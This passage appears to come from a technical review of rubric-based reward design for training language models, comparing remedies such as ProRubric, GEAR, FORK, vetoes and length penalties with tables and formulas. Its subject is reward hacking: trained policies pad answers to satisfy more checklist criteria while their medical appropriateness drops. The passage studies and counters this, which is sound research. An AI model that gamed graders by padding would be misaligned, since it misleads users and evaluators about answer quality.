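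Ryu and colleagues describe three earlier methods that also revise the criteria in response to what models write. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several strong but different responses and refines the rubric until it can separate them. This delays the point at which higher rewards stop corresponding to better answers, because a rubric that gives all good responses the same score can't guide further improvement. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025), which trains research agents, uses a changing set of criteria based on search results, covering both useful new content and bad behavior seen in the policy's responses. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records recurring failures during training and uses that record to revise both criteria and weights.

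These methods differ in whether they add criteria that reward new features or criteria that penalize new faults. A developer who wants less padding should check which kind a method actually produces, since continually adding criteria for what a response should include would keep rewarding the policy for writing more.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes removing criteria at random during training to reduce reward hacking. The idea resembles dropout in neural networks, which switches off random parts of a network so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them.

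The arithmetic shows how this differs from reweighting. Suppose each criterion stays in the rubric with probability $q$ at a given step, and the judge uses the same remaining criteria for every response to a prompt. For two responses $a$ and $b$, the average difference in total points is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_a-R_b]=q\sum_i w_i\,(s_{ia}-s_{ib}),$$

which is the original difference multiplied by $q$. Dropout leaves the average balance between presence and avoidance as it was. Any benefit has to come from the variation between steps, which makes it harder for a policy to profit from satisfying one particular criterion.

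That variation causes a problem when a rubric relies on a single avoidance criterion. In the fever rubric, the response that gives the urgent-care warning and asks the age earns 8 points, while the one that covers everything and also recommends aspirin earns 5. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, the first response scores higher whenever the aspirin criterion remains, which is half the time. When that criterion is removed, the aspirin response scores higher unless the fluids and temperature criteria are removed too. The aspirin response therefore scores higher 37.5% of the time, and the two tie 12.5% of the time.

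In a group of just these two responses, GRPO gives the higher-scoring one an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however far apart their scores are. The average push away from the aspirin response would therefore fall to an eighth of its original strength. A developer who uses dropout could avoid this by always keeping the criteria that penalize dangerous advice.

### Why added penalties do so little

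Gunjal and colleagues attribute the weak effect of their pitfall criteria to vague wording, which is plausible when a model writes the pitfalls without seeing any mistakes. But specific wording was not enough in mathematics. With one score per solution, pitfalls based on observed mistakes raised accuracy by only 0.4 points over training with no rubric. Vaguely worded criteria can also work. The one with the clearest effect in medicine included the imprecise phrase "suits the person asking".

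*Dilution* predicts that more weight helps. One heavy criterion helped, but heavier weights on existing criteria did not. The heavy criterion may have helped because it divided the responses almost evenly, with 54% of the starting model's answers failing it. If the verdicts were independent, all eight responses to a prompt would get the same verdict less than 1% of the time, so nearly every group would provide a training signal. A criterion that only a flawless answer can pass would rarely provide one, whatever its weight. Nobody has tested this directly by giving the same weight to criteria with different pass rates.

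*Judge error* is a problem for necessity, which judges assess poorly, but it is a less convincing explanation for the correctness result. Ryu and colleagues' judge agreed fairly well with stronger models on whether individual sentences were correct, yet adding a correctness criterion left the factual rating unchanged. The judge could apparently recognize many of the errors, but a single verdict on the whole response did little to reward the policy for making fewer of them.

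*Compensation* is consistent with all three of Ryu and colleagues' changes raising coverage further while precision stayed near 25%, because padding can itself earn back the points it loses. These experiments can't isolate this cause, though, because every reward they used still lets credit on one criterion make up for failure on another. Testing it requires keeping the wording of the criteria and changing only how their verdicts combine.

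## Training experiments that change how verdicts become a reward

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest to that test. One set of its training runs kept the wording of every medical criterion but had the judge return one verdict per group of criteria instead of one per criterion. The resulting policies lost less appropriateness than those trained with the ordinary sum, but they still finished well below the starting model. Other teams have let a single fault cancel credit earned elsewhere, discounted criteria whose preconditions fail, or scored the sentences of a response alongside the rubric.

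### Grouping criteria

The paper's own method, ProRubric, sorts a checklist into two to five *dimensions* that follow the stages of a task. For a patient with worrying symptoms, these might be ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and saying where the patient should go next. A dimension earns credit only if the response satisfies every criterion in it. Let $q_i=1$ if the response complies with criterion $i$, which for a negative-weight criterion means avoiding the fault. Let $W_k$ be the total weight in dimension $k$, ignoring signs. The reward is

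$$R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in k}q_i}{\sum_k W_k}.$$

Suppose the fever rubric's author puts the urgent-care warning and the aspirin criterion (A and E) in one group, with a weight of 10. The other three criteria (B, C and D) form a second group, with a weight of 5. X, Y and Z tied under the sum, but grouping puts X ahead of the other two:

| Answer | Reward, sum | Advantage, sum | Reward, groups | Advantage, groups |
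|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: gives only the urgent-care warning | 0.5 | +0.58 | 0.67 | +1.41 |
| Y: asks the age, mentions fluids, explains the thermometer | 0.5 | +0.58 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Z: covers everything wanted, and recommends aspirin | 0.5 | +0.58 | 0.33 | 0 |
| W: contains nothing on the list | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.41 |

GRPO now reinforces only X. Easy criteria also lose their fixed price. If the policy meets each criterion independently, with probability $p_i$, the value of improving on one of them is

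$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell}\prod_{j\in k,\;j\neq i}p_j.$$

Mentioning fluids therefore pays little unless the policy also tends to ask the age and explain the thermometer.

The same formula doesn't always penalize an answer for including something it should avoid. If Y also recommended aspirin, it would still score 0.33, because the missing warning had already made its first group fail. Under the sum, recommending aspirin would have lowered Y's score from 0.5 to 0. A rubric author who wants a dangerous recommendation to count against every answer should give that criterion its own group.

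ProRubric also has a model rewrite each group as a short paragraph describing what a good answer achieves. The paragraph ends with a *failure clause*, a condition, such as delaying urgent care, under which the answer gets no credit for that dimension, whatever else it contains. The clause can cover faults that no checklist item mentions. The judge reads the paragraph and returns one verdict on the whole dimension.

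### What grouping recovered

The researchers trained several variants on the medical prompts to separate the effects of these changes. The table gives each variant's average over three runs, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Ordinary weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
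| Same wording, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same wording, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost with the ordinary sum. The three runs with grouping varied a good deal, but the worst (31.9) still beat the best run with the sum (28.4). A model twice the size showed the same pattern, falling from 62.5 to 29.5 with the sum, 40.9 with grouping, 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with one overall rating.

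Policies trained with partial credit, where the judge scored each dimension from 0 to 3, did about as well as those trained on all-or-nothing verdicts. So did policies trained on a single overall rating (the implicit aggregation described earlier), which has no groups and no rule that every criterion must be met. Strictness therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement, and the paper doesn't claim that all-or-nothing scoring is better. In its account, the successful variants all avoid scoring each criterion in isolation and then adding up the scores.

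In each of these runs, the judge saw a group of criteria with an instruction that all must hold and gave one answer, rather than giving separate verdicts for a program to multiply. The judge may have applied the instruction literally or formed an impression of how well the response handled that part of the task. The experiment therefore changed the judge's task as well as the reward calculation.

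The evidence that failure clauses help is weak. Removing them lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, but the results of individual runs overlap, and the researchers deleted only sentences with explicit failure wording, so some failure conditions probably remained. It is also unclear whether ProRubric improves on simple grouping in medicine. When GPT-5.6-luna scored the same policies, grouped criteria got 22.4, the overall rating 21.6, ProRubric 20.3 and the sum 14.4, while the starting model got 33.7. Under both judges, the first three variants beat the sum, but none regains the starting model's score.

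With everything merged into one dimension, all eight responses received the same reward in 63–66% of groups. These groups gave GRPO no training signal, which may explain the lower coverage.

### Where the wording mattered

On the four general criteria that the researchers used to compare domains, ProRubric did better than the sum everywhere:

| Domain | Change from the starting model, sum | Change from the starting model, ProRubric |
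|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In dialogue, grouping the original criteria without rewriting them was enough to bring the score back to about the starting level. In science, grouping the original criteria gained 2.6 points over the sum, and using one overall rating gained between 0.5 and 3.2. Rewriting each criterion but still summing them gained about 2, but ProRubric, which both groups and rewrites the criteria, gained 7.5 on average and at least 5.0 in every run.

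The researchers think that science criteria, many of which require a derivation, overload a judge that has to read them in a long verbatim list. That is plausible, but the science rubrics also have fewer criteria than the others and, unlike them, some negative weights. Either way, a developer can't assume that regrouping an existing checklist will be enough.

ProRubric leaves one incentive to pad because it still adds up the dimensions. A policy can make up for failing one dimension by satisfying another, and extra material can help it satisfy more of them. The ProRubric policy's medical answers were more than three times as long as the starting model's. In comparisons without a rubric, GPT-5.6-luna still preferred the starting model in 80% of decided pairs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in only 33%. In response to the parent's message "My baby has a fever", the ProRubric policy wrote about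 5,300 characters, half as many as the policy trained on the sum, and its answer met both of the physicians' criteria.

### Vetoes

A veto stops compensation more harshly. Tian and colleagues, training models to answer questions about images, let one confirmed pitfall cancel the credit for every positive criterion and for a correct final answer. In the fever example, Z would drop to 0 while X and Y kept their 0.5. If Y recommended aspirin, it would lose its credit too, whether or not it included the warning.

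Under this rule, one wrong verdict can reduce a sound response's reward to 0. If a rubric has two pitfalls and the judge wrongly reports each in 3% of sound responses, about 6% of sound responses score 0. Tian and colleagues do not count a failed call to the judge as a violation, which prevents vetoes caused by technical faults but not those caused by wrong verdicts. When every response to a prompt triggers the veto, they all score 0, and the reward doesn't distinguish the better ones from the rest.

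Adding rubrics to a reward for correct answers raised the model's average on a set of general and academic image benchmarks from 66.25 to 67.74. A version that also tied credit to parts of the response reached 68.04. The researchers did not train a version without the veto, so we can't tell from these figures whether the veto helped.

### Criteria that depend on each other

Some criteria make sense only if another one is met. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*. A response shouldn't get full credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong, and it shouldn't lose points for omitting a medical disclaimer if it gives no medical advice. An ordinary sum of the criterion scores would still give that credit and deduct those points.

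Their method, GEAR, has a model mark such dependencies between the criteria before training. Each link has a *retention factor* $\lambda$, the share of the dependent criterion's score that survives when its condition fails. The researchers set it to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the criterion applies only if the condition holds. If $p_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, and $q_j$ is the adjusted score of a criterion it depends on, then

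$$q_i=p_i\prod_j\big(q_j+(1-q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big).$$

The reward is the usual weighted sum, with $q_i$ in place of $p_i$.

Imagine an extra criterion in the fever rubric for explaining why fever is dangerous in a young baby, with the urgent-care warning as a strong prerequisite. The judge is 90% sure that a response contains the explanation but only 10% sure that it contains the warning. The explanation's score falls from 0.9 to

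$$0.9\times(0.1+0.9\times0.2)\approx0.25.$$

A hard gate would reduce it to 0.

Lv and colleagues trained two small models with different rules and averaged their scores on a medical, a writing and a legal benchmark:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Dependencies as a hard gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Dependencies written into the criteria, then summed | 69.9 | 70.4 |
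| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The hard gate did worse than no gate. The researchers attribute this to noisy verdicts, since one wrong "not met" removes valid credit for everything that depends on it. This result is relevant to the grouping experiment because the hard gate is the closest anyone has come to applying a strict rule to separate verdicts. Grouping may have worked in medicine partly because the judge could read the criteria together and overlook a trivial miss. The two results aren't directly comparable, though. All three of these benchmarks score responses with rubrics, so they would detect only part of the harm found using the physicians' criteria.

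Writing the conditions into the criteria recovered just over half of GEAR's gain and needs no new formula. For example, "explains why fever is dangerous in a young baby" becomes "warns that a young baby needs urgent care and explains why". The drawback is that this makes the criterion compound, and compound criteria are the kind on which judges most often give credit for half an answer.

GEAR's gain depends on linking the right criteria. With the links shuffled at random, the medical score was 55.8, slightly below the sum's 56.7 and far below GEAR's 62.9. But GEAR also discounts criteria whose conditions hold. It kept an average of only 27% of their value by the judge's scores, or 65% in a smaller set of cases that people labeled. So some of the benefit may come from giving dependent criteria less weight in general.

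Human raters compared 250 pairs of responses and, excluding ties, preferred GEAR's in 72.9% of them. They judged how well the responses fit the rubric, not whether the facts were right, so the comparison doesn't fill the gap left by the medical studies.

### Scoring each sentence

All of these rules start from the rubric and ask how much credit its criteria deserve. Ryu and colleagues keep ordinary coverage as it is and add a second measurement, which starts from the response. Their reward, called FORK, works as follows:

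1. A model splits the response into sentences and drops greetings, headings and transitions.
2. The judge decides which criteria each sentence helps to meet. Every criterion has one unit of credit, which its sentences share equally.
3. The judge sets a threshold for the response. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches the threshold.
4. The judge separately checks whether each sentence is correct.
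5. Precision, $P$, is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct.
6. The reward combines precision with coverage, $C$, through a weighted harmonic mean:

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2P+C}.$$

With $\beta=1$ the two count equally, and a larger $\beta$ favors coverage. Sharing the credit exposes repetition. If a policy recommends the same medicine four times, each sentence gets a quarter of the credit, and all four may fall below the threshold.

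Take a rubric with four equally weighted criteria. One response has four sentences, all necessary and correct, and meets three criteria. Another has twelve sentences and meets all four criteria, but only four of its sentences are both necessary and correct. Coverage alone gives them 0.75 and 1. FORK with $\beta=1$ reverses the order:

$$\frac{2\times1\times0.75}{1+0.75}=0.86\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{2\times\frac13\times1}{\frac13+1}=0.5.$$

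Adding a sentence now risks lowering the reward. If the shorter response gains a sentence that meets the fourth criterion, its reward rises to 1, but if the new sentence is padding, the reward falls to 0.77. The addition raises the expected reward only if the sentence has at least a 37% chance of meeting the criterion. For a response with twelve sentences that meets three criteria and has four good sentences, the required chance is still 21%. By contrast, a yes-or-no criterion against false claims almost stops deterring errors once a response is long.

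### Results with FORK and its variants

Ryu and colleagues trained the same starting model on the same medical prompts as in their experiments with altered criteria. They also tested simpler versions of FORK, all with the same harmonic mean:

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Length in characters | Win rate, RubricHub medicine | Win rate, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | | |
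| Ordinary weighted sum | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% | 74.1% |
| FORK, judge asked directly what is necessary | 33.8% | 47.7% | 4,312 | 44.0% | 63.4% |
| FORK, precision criteria written before training | 38.0% | 35.1% | 6,748 | 20.7% | 32.6% |
| FORK, precision criteria written during training | 36.8% | 39.3% | 6,699 | 14.3% | 14.0% |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% | 71.6% |

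FORK's policy beat its starting model on 68.0% of the RubricHub prompts, and precision was higher at the end of training than at the start. With the original coverage reward, which is an ordinary sum, the win rate was 3.1%. The paper's abstract understates this difference. In a sentence about the original reward, it compares 68.0% with 10.6%, which is the win rate of OnlineRubrics, the method that adds criteria during training.

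Setting $\beta$ to 1.25 brought coverage back to 35.8%, level with the ordinary sum. Precision was 49.0%, and answers were less than half as long as the sum's. That policy also met 42.9% of the avoidance criteria, compared with 37.2% under the sum and 40.4% for the starting model, although the weight on avoidance had not changed. In science, the same setting raised the win rate from 38.6% to 61.5% on RubricHub prompts and from 16.1% to 67.1% on ResearchQA, where coverage fell from 64.4% to 58.9%.

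Replacing the credit system with a direct question about necessity lowered the win rate on RubricHub by 24 points, which fits the earlier finding that judges assess necessity poorly without help. The two versions that measured precision with prompt-specific criteria did even worse. In one, a model wrote the criteria in advance after comparing the starting model's response with a padded one from a trained policy. In the other, it wrote them during training from the policy's latest response.

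That ranking depends on the instructions GPT-5.4 is given for choosing. With a second set, taken from the OnlineRubrics work, the policy trained with criteria written in advance won 88.6% of RubricHub comparisons instead of 20.7%. FORK won 84.8%, and the version with a direct question won 84.6%. FORK beats the starting model under both sets of instructions, but its lead over the simpler versions doesn't hold under the second. Each result comes from a single training run.

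The method in the last row of the table doesn't use a rubric sum. The judge compares the policy's response with one from the starting model on coverage, necessity and correctness, and the policy gets 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The trained policy wins almost as often as FORK and writes answers of the same length, but its coverage rose by only 4.9 points, against 9.9 for FORK. Its win rate should also be discounted somewhat, because it was trained specifically to beat the starting model in a judge's comparison. This reward will become less informative as the policy improves, since every response that beats the starting model scores 1.

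### The choice of average

Combining precision and coverage with a harmonic mean limits how much a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. For example, a response of one sound sentence that meets one of four criteria has perfect precision but only 25% coverage. It scores 0.63 with a plain average and 0.4 with a harmonic mean.

Ryu and colleagues trained a policy with the plain average instead of the harmonic mean to see whether the choice matters. Precision was 55.3%, slightly above FORK's 53.2%, but coverage was only 26.2%, compared with FORK's 32.5%. Saying less was apparently an easy way for the policy to earn reward. So the harmonic mean protects coverage, but removing it also removes the padding.

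Favoring coverage more strongly has its own limit. With $\beta=2$, coverage was 35.5% and precision 43.6%, both lower than with $\beta=1.25$.

### Length limits and penalties

Penalizing long answers is simpler than these changes, but it has little effect if most answers fall below the penalty's threshold. Every rubric run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* penalized responses above 4,096 tokens. An average answer of 11,700 characters is probably 2,500 to 3,000 tokens, so most answers could grow to four times their original length without being penalized.

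Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness only to 27.1, and coverage fell from 32.1 to 30.4. The penalty starts 4,096 tokens below the limit, so if that margin stayed the same, this run penalized length from the first token. Its answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the starting length. Moderate shortening therefore doesn't repair the answers, but the run didn't test a policy whose answers had to stay near their original length.

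Policies trained with ProRubric also did better than those trained with the sum when both had to answer within 2,048 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the ProRubric policies' answers in 83% of decided pairs in medicine and 79% in science.

The researchers also tried adding a KL penalty, which their main runs lacked:

| KL coefficient | Sum: appropriateness | Sum: coverage | Sum: length | ProRubric: appropriateness | ProRubric: coverage | ProRubric: length |
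|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 | 53.6 | 28.4 | 3,300 |

With the sum, the penalty restored appropriateness only at a strength that also prevented most of the learning. With a small penalty, coverage fell almost to its starting level of 26.6 and answers got longer. ProRubric with a penalty coefficient of 0.01 looks more promising. It kept almost half of the coverage gain that ProRubric made without the penalty, and it ended 6 points below the starting model on appropriateness instead of 17. The paper treats the penalty mainly as a control, but this may be the best setting in the study for a developer who cares about both scores.

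Ryu and colleagues compared FORK with other rubric rewards, not with a carefully chosen per-word penalty, so FORK's short answers don't show whether length control could work by itself.

### Length in reported scores

Evaluators have also begun to correct for length. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports HealthBench scores adjusted for the length of the final response. OpenAI explains that longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria and that needless length makes answers less useful. To set the correction, it ran several of its models at different levels of verbosity and fitted a straight line to the results. A 2,000-character answer keeps its score, and each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 2.99 points out of 100. Shorter answers gain points at the same rate.

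The correction reorders the company's own models:

| Model | Average length in characters | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1 drops from first place to last. At this rate, the adjustment would subtract 52 points for the 8,700 characters that the ordinary sum added to the small medical policy's answers, against a coverage gain of 5.5. The 52-point figure is not a literal estimate, because it extends a straight line far beyond the lengths in the table and applies it to a different kind of model. Still, an unadjusted gain of a few points means little when answers have quadrupled in length.

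The correction for the 34 physician-written consensus criteria is 0.20 points per 500 characters, so longer answers gain almost nothing on them. This supports using these criteria to check policies that have learned to pad their answers.

The same length deduction could serve as a training penalty. A 100-character sentence would lose 0.6 points, and each criterion in a rubric of 26 equally weighted criteria is worth 3.8, so adding the sentence would raise the expected score if it had more than about a 16% chance of meeting a new criterion. Unlike FORK, this penalty would deduct as much for a necessary sentence as for a false one of the same length, and a policy could respond by cutting either.

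### Missing penalties or additive scoring

These experiments are relevant to a dispute over what goes wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that too many faults go unpenalized, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the weighted sum.

Grouping the same criteria improved the answers, so the list of criteria can't be the whole explanation. The sum can't be either, because two of the medical variants, the overall rating and the single dimension, don't use one and still finished about 17 points below the starting model. Removing the sum recovered less than 40% of the loss. However, a judge given a long checklist may reward ticked items even when it isn't asked to add them up, and the experiment can't rule that out.

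The general criterion on whether an answer stays in scope and suits the person asking provides another test, because the researchers added it under three scoring rules:

| Scoring rule | Appropriateness without the criterion | Appropriateness with the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One overall rating | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Neither explanation seems complete on its own. Adding the criterion gained 6 to 8 points under every rule, and changing the rule gained about 9 to 11 points with or without the criterion, so the two problems look largely separate. The criterion's gain may be inflated because the criterion resembles the physicians' test. Even with both remedies, the policies fall at least 10 points short.

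FORK supports the explanation that padding comes from missing penalties. It keeps the weighted sum for coverage, and padding disappeared even when a plain average combined coverage with precision. Additive scoring is therefore compatible with concise answers, as long as some part of the reward measures unnecessary and false content. The same team also tried two general criteria that covered almost exactly what FORK measures, but they barely helped. Each gave a single verdict on the whole response, whereas FORK's precision score falls with every bad sentence. The targeted negative criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues propose would have the same problem unless they measured how much of a response is at fault.

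Selecting answers with these rubrics did no visible harm to appropriateness, whereas optimizing against their sum cut it by half. When ProRubric trained the starting model to imitate RubricHub's published answers, each the best of six by rubric score, appropriateness rose to 66.3. The two results aren't directly comparable, because choosing the best of six applies much less optimization pressure than 300 steps of reinforcement learning, and the policy was copying answers it hadn't written.

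The two remedies, FORK and ProRubric, were tested with different starting models and judges, so their results can't be used to rank them. On HealthBench prompts, GPT-5.4 preferred FORK's policy to its starting model 74.1% of the time. GPT-5.6-luna preferred ProRubric's policy to its starting model in about 20% of decided pairs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in about 67%. No one has trained a policy that combines ProRubric's dimensions with FORK's check on each sentence.
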